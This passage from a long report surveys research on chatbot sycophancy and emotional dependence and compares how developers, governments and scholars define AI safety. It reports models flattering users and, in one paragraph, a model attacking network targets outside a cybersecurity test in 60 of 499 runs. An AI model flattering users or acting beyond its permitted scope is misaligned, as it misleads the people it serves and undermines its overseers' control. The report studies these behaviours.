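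Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality and were about 13 percent more willing to use the same adviser again. A company that trains on ratings or maximizes repeat use therefore has an incentive to make its model sycophantic. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgments.

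One of the experiments also varied the style of the replies, making some friendly and human and others neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on whether participants felt they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship, so making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder probably would not protect its users. Ibrahim and colleagues instead studied whether training a model to sound warm changes what it says.

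The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show the difference between approval and criticism, part of which may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. The study also measured intentions immediately after the advice, not whether anyone later made up with a friend. Reddit verdicts can also be wrong, but Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used other people's judgments as the baseline.

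### Loneliness, attachment and dependence

A chatbot could give accurate advice and still harm users if they came to rely on it in place of other people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI tested this with 981 adults. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

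Participants were slightly less lonely at the end but spent slightly less time with other people. Since everyone used a chatbot, something else, such as holidays, could have caused these changes. The differences between randomly assigned groups are more informative, but they were small. At the same level of use, people who used the engaging voice ended 0.03 points lower than text users on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than open-ended ones, but 0.06 points less dependent.

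People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialized less. This held even after the researchers adjusted for people's earlier scores. But the participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonely, or people who were becoming lonely may have used it more.

More empathy did not consistently go with more dependence. An automated classifier found empathy in 43 percent of the engaging voice's messages and 29 percent of the neutral voice's, but users of the engaging voice were no more dependent. Text had the highest share, 47 percent, and its users were more dependent than users of either voice. Users' beliefs about the empathy may matter more. Those who thought the chatbot shared their emotions tended to be more dependent, while those who thought it recognized and cared about their distress tended to socialize more. These are also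 correlations, so they do not show that the beliefs caused either outcome.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's manner more directly. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 70B to make versions that sought a relationship with the user and versions that avoided one. Relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday, while another 1,506 had only one conversation.

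At first, users found relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, and users never found these versions more helpful. But they felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew during the month. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Appeal and attachment were greatest at moderate levels of relationship-seeking.

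These results add to the evidence against relying on short-term ratings. A developer who measured only how engaging people found the first conversation would overestimate how much they would enjoy the twentieth and miss their growing attachment. But the trial does not show that ordinary empathy causes attachment, because the relationship-seeking versions also pretended to have feelings and a past.

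### Keeping empathy without agreement

Developers can train a model on situations in which it tends to give in to users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader to examine about 38,000 conversations in which users asked what to do in their own lives. The grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9 percent when they didn't.

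Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships, in which users criticized Claude's first assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. To test the resulting models, Anthropic gave them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had already been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it was also less sycophantic on other topics. When one user asked whether some text messages seemed clingy, Opus 4.7 said they did not, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

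Anthropic also changed other parts of the training and says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new data. The comparison measured sycophancy but not warmth, so a model could have scored well by becoming colder.

Another approach is to vary the tone by task. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* trained models to be direct about mathematics, professional about medicine, firm with users who want agreement and warm with users who need emotional support. For a small Llama model, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7 to 9.6 percent, so about nine in ten were still sycophantic. Training for warmth in every task improved empathy more consistently. In a preliminary trial with one small model, the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to reward empathy, which improved, but factual recall and honesty got worse. A developer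 who wants a model to be empathetic, accurate and honest therefore needs to reward all three.

Instructions about when to be warm can also help. The same paper found that telling GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply lowered its accuracy on general knowledge questions from 73 to 62 percent. Of the instructions the researchers tried, telling it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts produced the highest score. Results for the small Llama model were less consistent. Telling it to be warm in every reply improved its mathematics but halved its accuracy on medical reasoning.

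FIGS tests much newer models and measures both kinds of failure. In each of its 500 scenarios, another model plays a user who sends five messages and keeps pressing for a preferred answer. A judge then scores sycophancy separately from failures of empathy, such as ignoring, exaggerating or dismissing what the user shared. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models with ordinary instructions and with instructions to put accuracy first. For four of the models, they also wrote balanced instructions, which asked the model to be firm about facts and recognize feelings. The table gives the percentage of conversations that two of these models failed.

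| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: empathy | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Balanced | 24.9 | 0.9 | 8.2 | at most 0.9 |

With ordinary instructions, the eight models were sycophantic in 26 to 64 percent of the relevant conversations. These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept the one it failed. A test with a single question can miss sycophancy, since 94 percent of the failures came after the model's first reply.

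The accuracy instructions made all eight models less sycophantic but also less empathic, though for three of them the loss of empathy could be due to chance. A test of sycophancy alone would have shown only the improvement. The balanced instructions reduced sycophancy by about half or more in all four models tested, without making empathy failures more common. Some trade-off remained, because the accuracy instructions reduced sycophancy further. Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the balanced instructions by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so the gains may be smaller in other conversations.

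## What laboratories and governments count as safety

When OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, none of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Classifying a problem as a safety problem can affect whether anyone must test for it before release, who runs the test, and whether a bad result can delay the model. Developers, governments and scientific panels define safety differently, and several include either bias or emotional dependence but not both.

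### What can delay a model

The leading developers each publish a framework for severe risks that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and describes the protections a model needs once it crosses one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

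OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how OpenAI applies it. In one test, the model answered 322 questions about fixing failed virology experiments. Human experts averaged 22.1 percent, and OpenAI set its threshold at 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.8 percent. It exceeded the thresholds on three of four such tests, so OpenAI rated it "High" for biological and chemical risk and kept the safeguards for that rating.

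Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the top rating, "Critical", in cybersecurity. The framework then required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model and monitored all work in which the model used tools. Staff could not use it until it passed new tests of whether it stays within its instructions, and OpenAI paused any work that did not meet the new rules.

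Bias is unlikely to trigger this process. The April 2025 version of the framework tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that steers women towards savings accounts and men towards shares could cost women a lot of money over forty years, but the loss would be gradual, and human advisers caused it long before AI did. The 2025 version also dropped persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked since 2023.

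Anthropic and Google DeepMind make a similar division. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The system card also reported scores for political and discriminatory bias, including the near-perfect BBQ result, but they did not affect that decision. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has covered harmful manipulation, meaning models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. This category is closer to emotional influence than OpenAI's list is, but it would not cover a user who simply grows too fond of a chatbot.

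OpenAI also publishes bias results outside its severe-risk framework. For example, its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included results on BBQ, a bias benchmark. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* describes how the company based its 500-prompt test of political bias on the Model Spec, its rulebook for how ChatGPT should behave. A biased answer therefore counts as a failure to follow the rulebook rather than a severe risk.

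Such a failure could still stop a release, since OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking one. This commitment is weaker than a threshold because managers must decide each time how bad the behaviour is and whether it outweighs the benefits of release.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that developers define their own risk thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification, and largely design the safety tests for their own models. Government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. A company could make bias a condition of release, or later drop that condition, at any time.

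### Emotional reliance becomes a standard test

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs that someone is becoming exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations, so enjoying a chat does not count.

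OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week, or 150,000 of every 100 million, show possible signs of heightened attachment, as do 0.03 percent of messages. These conversations are rare and hard to detect, so even a small rate of false alarms could change the estimates considerably.

More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project by writing model answers, rating replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 to encourage users who are attached to the AI to connect with other people. In OpenAI's example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

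The new test revealed many failures that OpenAI had been missing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the August 2025 version of GPT-5 a score of 0.507 for emotional reliance and the October version 0.976, where 1 means that no answer broke the rules. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so the August score does not mean that half of ordinary replies encouraged dependence. The improvement was also smaller when judged by clinicians, who found 42 percent fewer undesirable answers from the October version than from GPT-4o, an older model. Across the project's tests, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

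A model can pass this test without being empathic, because OpenAI defines the test as checking that the model does not produce content forbidden by OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment. A curt reply that ignored the user's loneliness might pass. OpenAI does ask for empathy in some cases, such as when it tells models in the Model Spec to respond "safely and empathetically" to signs of delusion or mania. But the test it added to the baseline is meant to limit one harm that warmth can cause, which is a separate problem from a lack of warmth.

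By September 2026, the test had become more demanding. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had another model play the user in a long conversation that could change course depending on the replies. It checked every reply instead of only the last. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rules are stricter for users who are, or seem to be, under 18. With them, the model must not play a romantic partner or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

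The announcement guaranteed that OpenAI would run the test, but it did not set a score that a model must reach. A comparison with the previous model can show a decline, but not whether either model is good enough.

### The British institute changes its name

Britain's government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted its research to range from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the gravest dangers AI might pose, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reports that the institute had invited grant applications on such subjects, including whether AI in transport or emergency services could reinforce social biases.

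In February 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee on February 24, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. "It will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech," he wrote. His department would handle those through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination by AI.

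The government therefore moved responsibility for bias elsewhere without declaring it unimportant. The move still matters because the two bodies do different work. The institute tests leading models, sometimes before the public can use them, and Kyle told it to take a leading role in testing models wherever they come from. A programme that funds anti-bias tools may help an employer fix a screening system, but it does not test the next model from OpenAI or Google for bias.

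Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization in London, told The Independent that the change could leave a range of harms unaddressed. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organization, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, replied that its focus "from the start has been on security". This is hard to reconcile with the remit Sunak gave it, although most of its work may always have been on security.

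The institute was still focusing on the danger of AI escaping human control, although Meyer also suggested that it no longer seemed to be. Kyle's letter, written ten days later, warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra for this danger by giving it difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated network and watching for attacks on targets outside the exercise. OpenAI reports that such attacks occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

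The institute no longer works on bias but still studies emotional attachment to AI, so a security institute's name alone is a poor guide to what it studies. Its researchers helped run the four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots by Kirk and colleagues.

### American rules on bias and "woke AI"

In the United States, federal officials removed AI fairness from research agreements and made a different idea of fairness a condition of government contracts. Wired reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had sent a new agreement to outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute. The agency had dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it expected of them, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards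 and Innovation.

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers. The order objects to models changing the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, as Gemini had done in 2024. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write the principles into their contracts.

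The order does not classify bias as a safety issue, and it cannot block a release, since a developer may still sell a failing model to customers outside the federal government. But losing federal customers is a more concrete penalty than most voluntary safety frameworks carry. The order also covers only part of what fairness researchers study, since a model that is neutral between the political parties could still give Black and white patients different medical advice.

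Colorado took almost the opposite approach. Its 2024 law on high-risk AI, as passed, required developers and users of systems that make important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful differences in how a system affects protected groups, even unintended ones. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026. In another order in December 2025, Trump criticized the law by name, arguing that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on different groups.

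This dispute stems from the familiar conflict between equal results and equally accurate scores. A lender could therefore meet a demand for accuracy and still have to explain unequal results under a discrimination law. Both sides can argue their case without calling it a safety issue.

### Frontier laws and companion laws

State laws on the most capable models cover a much narrower range of risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,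 or evading its developer's control.

A chatbot that steered a million women away from well-paid careers, or made a million people lonelier, would not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also concentrates on catastrophic harm. Neither law requires developers to test for bias, although discrimination law may still apply to whoever uses the model.

Other laws in the same two states treat some emotional harm as a safety issue. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that run AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and remind them regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol against content that encourages suicide. When a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least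 every three hours.

These requirements are easier to enforce than a general ban on emotional dependence. An inspector can check whether a reminder appeared after three hours, but deciding whether someone has become too attached requires knowing about the rest of their life. But a company can comply while its chatbot still encourages attachment. A notice that the partner was artificial might not have prevented the attachment that Kirk and colleagues observed.

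### Europe's two sets of duties

The European Union's AI Act deals with severe risks and discrimination in different parts of the law. Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines broadly as large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Since the EU treats freedom from discrimination as a fundamental right, widespread bias could in principle count as a systemic risk.

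In practice, most attention goes to a shorter list. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice to help developers show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider whether their model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to conclude that it does not.

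The Act's duties on discrimination depend instead on a system's use. Programs that screen job applicants or assess people for loans count as high-risk, and their providers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents, as the United Nations panel notes. The Act counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, along with deaths and damage to infrastructure.

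A biased hiring tool could therefore cause a "serious incident" in Europe, but this would not be a "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53. Europe also assigns responsibility differently. The college that uses a chatbot to rank nursing applicants may have legal duties that the chatbot's developer does not share, because only the college chose that use.

### What the international reports cover

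Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 commissioned a series of scientific reports on AI safety. The early editions covered safety broadly. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) discussed bias and the underrepresentation of some groups. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had a separate section on bias, which it classed as a type of AI malfunction alongside unreliability and loss of control.

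Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they state that this leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. They chose this focus because evidence about frontier risks is especially uncertain, which makes a careful review most useful there, and because other bodies were already preparing to cover the broader concerns. They also point out that the Bletchley Declaration recognized fairness and human rights as well as the particular risks of the most advanced systems.

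The 2026 edition still covers emotional dependence. Its chapter on risks to human autonomy includes the effects of companion apps, and other chapters cover manipulation and the labour market. Losing a job or becoming attached to a chatbot is not a catastrophe in the sense of SB 53, so the report does not simply include catastrophes and exclude everyday harms. Companion apps are newer than biased software, which may explain their different treatment more than severity does.

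The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report expected to complement other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel, which has 40 members from every region. The panel published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, so the safety report's narrower scope does not mean that he considers bias unimportant.

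The panel covers diversity, fairness and empathy. It warns that dependence on a few models could make knowledge and culture more uniform, and that badly designed or tested systems can contribute to discrimination. It finds that AI companions can reduce loneliness in the short term but also create risks of dependence and manipulation. It also links sycophantic answers to severe mental health incidents, including deaths, though some of that evidence comes from court cases in which the cause is still in dispute.

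The United Nations panel's clearest example of unfair performance causing physical danger is a mistranslation. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, translation software has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides". The panel also reports that models produce unsafe content more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A developer that tested its safeguards only in English would overestimate how well they protect people who use other languages.

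The panel covers more topics, but it does not define safety more broadly. Its subject is the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and it puts most of its material on discrimination under human rights and culture. Its mandate also excludes military uses, which many people would consider an obvious safety concern.

### Who includes what

The table shows how each framework, institution or law classifies bias and emotional dependence, and what follows when it covers a risk. Entries for laws describe their main provisions.

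| Framework, institution or law | Bias or discrimination | Emotional dependence | Consequence for covered risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not a tracked risk | Not a tracked risk | Can require safeguards before use or release |
| OpenAI's other tests | BBQ and political bias | Standard since October 2025 | Results guide training and may affect release |
| Anthropic's severe-risk policy | Tested separately | Not a main category | Can require stricter protections |
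| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Not a main category | Only as part of harmful manipulation | Can require safeguards before release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Outside its focus since 2025 | Some research | Tests and advice, with no general power to block a model |
| US order on "woke AI" | Ideological bias only | No | Condition of federal contracts |
| Colorado's 2024 law, as passed | Yes | No | Duty of reasonable care |
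| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Published frameworks and incident reports |
| California and New York companion laws | No | Partly, through reminders and crisis rules | Duties for companies that run companions |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Possible, but not on the short list | Only as part of harmful manipulation | Duty to assess and reduce the risk |
| EU rules on high-risk uses | Yes | No | Checks on data and reports of serious incidents |
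| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Own section | No section of its own | Advice to governments |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Left out | Under human autonomy | Advice to governments |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Advice to governments |

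## Whether fairness, diversity and empathy belong to AI safety

Laboratories and governments define safety to suit their own duties, so their definitions cannot settle what the term should cover. Philosophers, engineers and policy researchers also disagree about its scope. The broad conception of AI safety includes every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, while the narrow conception is limited to catastrophic harm or to the kinds of harm that safety engineering has traditionally covered. Which definition people adopt can affect which projects get funded, which researchers work together and which experts governments consult.

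### The argument from harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broad conception. Applied to bias, their argument runs as follows:

1. A research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.
2. Biased AI systems harm people, for example by costing them jobs or money.
3. Research on bias aims to prevent or reduce that harm.
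4. Research on bias therefore belongs to AI safety.

Few people deny the second premise, so most of the dispute is about the first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept the first premise if asked, but do not act on it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend it using conceptual engineering, a method of choosing the concept that would serve people best. They want a concept of AI safety that explains what established safety research has in common and helps to reduce harm.

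They argue that a definition limited to catastrophes does badly on both counts. Most technical safety research uses today's models and is not specific to catastrophes. A method for examining a model's inner workings could help explain why it produces hate speech or bomb instructions, since the text it learned from is the cause of both.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) supports this point. It used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72 percent were mainly about how models work inside, how to provoke bad behaviour, or how to train models to behave well. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about controlling or detecting deceptive AI, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The count leaves out preprints and company reports, where much research on catastrophic risk appears, and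 some of the other safety papers may have been motivated by concern about catastrophe.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field devoted to catastrophes would automatically pass over other projects, even those that would prevent more harm. It would also reward researchers for how they describe their work. If two teams ran the same experiment on a current model, only the team that mentioned future systems would count as doing safety research. Companies could also advertise their commitment to safety while resisting effective regulation.

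Other writers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards, estimates their likelihood and reduces them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this view would exclude proposals to license powerful models and philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power. Traditional engineering also has no equivalent of a machine that pursues its own goals.

One worry is that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that research on catastrophes would still come first wherever it was expected to prevent the most harm. But their answer depends on the field ranking projects correctly. Funders may prefer research on harms that are easy to measure, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that work on existing systems is easier to do and to assess. A broad field could therefore drift towards present harms even when future ones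 deserved more attention.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that large AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with current systems. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and asked for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions that use it. The University of Washington's hiring experiment supports this approach. Participants followed biased recommendations, so testing the model alone could not have shown whether human review would correct the bias.

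Lazar and Nelson also want safety to include risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. This is separate from the case for studying institutions, because someone who cares only about catastrophes may also need to study them. For example, a laboratory that fears the theft of a dangerous model has to understand what might tempt its staff to steal it. The sociotechnical approach has attracted people with different priorities. Kirk-Giannini and a researcher from the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse), co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025).

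### The case for separate names

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, objects that using one word for such different problems makes people think less clearly. *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes him as saying that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks". Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, similarly advised people to name their specific concern, such as deepfakes.

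This is good advice, but it doesn't show that bias lies outside safety. Cancer and broken legs need different specialists, but both belong to medicine. The comparison also counts against Harding and Kirk-Giannini's recommendation that laboratories should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, because a company can consider both kinds of work safety and still keep the specialists apart.

Albergotti's own objection is that no single organization could do so many different jobs well. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects American workers from physical harm. Albergotti imagines it also having to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. But the United States has another agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, to deal with discrimination at work. The comparison therefore supports dividing the work only if another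 body takes on what the first leaves out. That did not fully happen when Britain moved bias out of its AI institute's remit.

An attendee at a 2024 meeting of a committee that advises the White House told Albergotti that a broad definition of AI safety mixes disputed subjects, such as content moderation, with undisputed ones, such as preventing biological weapons. The political worry is that conservatives might reject all of AI safety if they came to see it as "woke AI". Google's pictures of Black founding fathers, published that winter, made this worry more concrete.

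Later events partly support this, since the American and British institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Neither case shows that a narrower definition would have kept the word in the name, and the British institute continued its work on severe risks under its new name.

Catastrophic risk is also political. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) discusses American limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Supporters can present these limits as a safety measure because they restrict who can build powerful models. Wang points out that rising tension with China might increase existential risk as much as reduce it, and that talk of safety hides this trade-off. Some supposedly divisive subjects, by contrast, have support in both American parties. Nelson cited young people's mental health and fraud against the elderly as examples to Albergotti.

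Each side also accuses the other of changing the meaning of "safety". Yudkowsky guesses that some bias researchers want to broaden it to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Nelson replies that safety always had a broad meaning and that Britain tried to narrow it in 2023. Both sides have some historical support. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda from 2016, was about "unintended and harmful behavior" in general, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that some people have used the phrase "AI safety" for catastrophes as long as it has existed. Neither definition would be more useful today just because it was older.

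The last complaint is that the broad definition excludes nothing. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said that the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". That may be true of the declaration, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition has limits. It leaves out research on whether anyone can legitimately use AI to govern others, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on AI that helps people to flourish. For example, a project on a new form of political representation might be valuable without preventing any harm.

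### How the meaning of safety has grown

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes the change without taking a side. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual broadening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The word later spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet, which Haslam calls horizontal creep, and to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act, which he calls vertical creep.

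Fearnley and Habli measure creep against the definition of safety used in safety science, the discipline behind industrial standards for cars, aircraft and power stations. Under that definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Since no machine is free of risk, someone has to judge how likely and severe a harm can be before the risk is unacceptable. Harm to health traditionally means death, injury or severe psychological damage such as trauma.

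According to Fearnley and Habli, horizontal creep has extended AI safety to injustices, such as biased hiring, and to existential risk. Vertical creep has extended it to milder effects on mental well-being, such as low mood or overreliance on a chatbot. They attribute much of this to the technology itself. Power station engineers had no reason to consider loneliness, because a power station could not hold personal conversations with millions of people.

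People who want to limit safety to catastrophes therefore cannot appeal to this older meaning, because on Fearnley and Habli's account it also excludes their main concern. That exclusion is questionable, since human extinction would obviously harm human health. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also covers the loss of human control over the future, and that safety science has concentrated on direct and immediate damage. Existential risk may be better described as a familiar kind of harm on a larger scale, combined with a new concern about human freedom.

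They do not judge whether the growth is good or bad overall. One benefit is that engineers may notice how risks combine. Another is clearer safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If "safe" might refer to many harms, a developer has to state which ones the argument covers and for whom. A hospital that bought a chatbot could then see that the developer had tested whether it gives dangerous medical advice, but not whether it gives some patients worse advice than others.

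The drawbacks of a broad definition include quarrels within the field and the risk that the term will cover too much to guide anyone. A broad definition can also help a company mislead people. Richard Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when developers present general improvements in ability as progress on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a similar word for companies that exploit the narrow definition, so neither definition prevents companies from misleading people. Fearnley and Habli advise people to say which conception they are using, which would help in both cases.

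### When a safety test hides a political choice

Some critics of AI companies are wary of the broad conception for a different reason. They accept that injustice is serious but fear that calling it a safety problem will lead people to treat a political question as a technical one.

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, compares calls for "safe AI" to an earlier appeal to safety in American civil rights. According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, the Truman administration defended Black Americans against white mobs by appealing to a right to safety from "lawless violence", which implied that lawful violence was acceptable. Reformers then worked to make police forces more professional, and had less opportunity to question how much violence the state should use. Chen fears that "safe AI" will similarly leave activists checking audits and reports when they want to challenge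 worker surveillance or mass data collection.

In the nursing course described earlier, for example, an auditor could confirm that a model's scores were equally accurate for northern and southern applicants and declare the system safe, without examining why southern schools produced fewer strong records or whether the city should train more nurses. Even the choice of what to equalize is political. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that people must negotiate a goal before an AI system can pursue it, so the system cannot supply that agreement itself. Agreement may be hard to reach, since *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) distinguishes six competing conceptions of justice.

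Chen's historical comparison shows a danger more than an inevitable result. Moving bias back to AI ethics would not remove that danger, because Silva found that 69 percent of ethics papers also relied on automated measurements, compared with 94 percent of safety papers. Technical work can also help a political campaign. Critics of the COMPAS risk scores, for example, used error rates to start a public argument about fairness in the courts.

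Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition leaves questions about power and legitimacy outside safety, so it is compatible with much of what Chen wants. In practice, though, a safety certificate may persuade people that those questions no longer matter. Silva documents how rarely safety research deals with race, but also warns against absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms".

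### How far apart the two fields are

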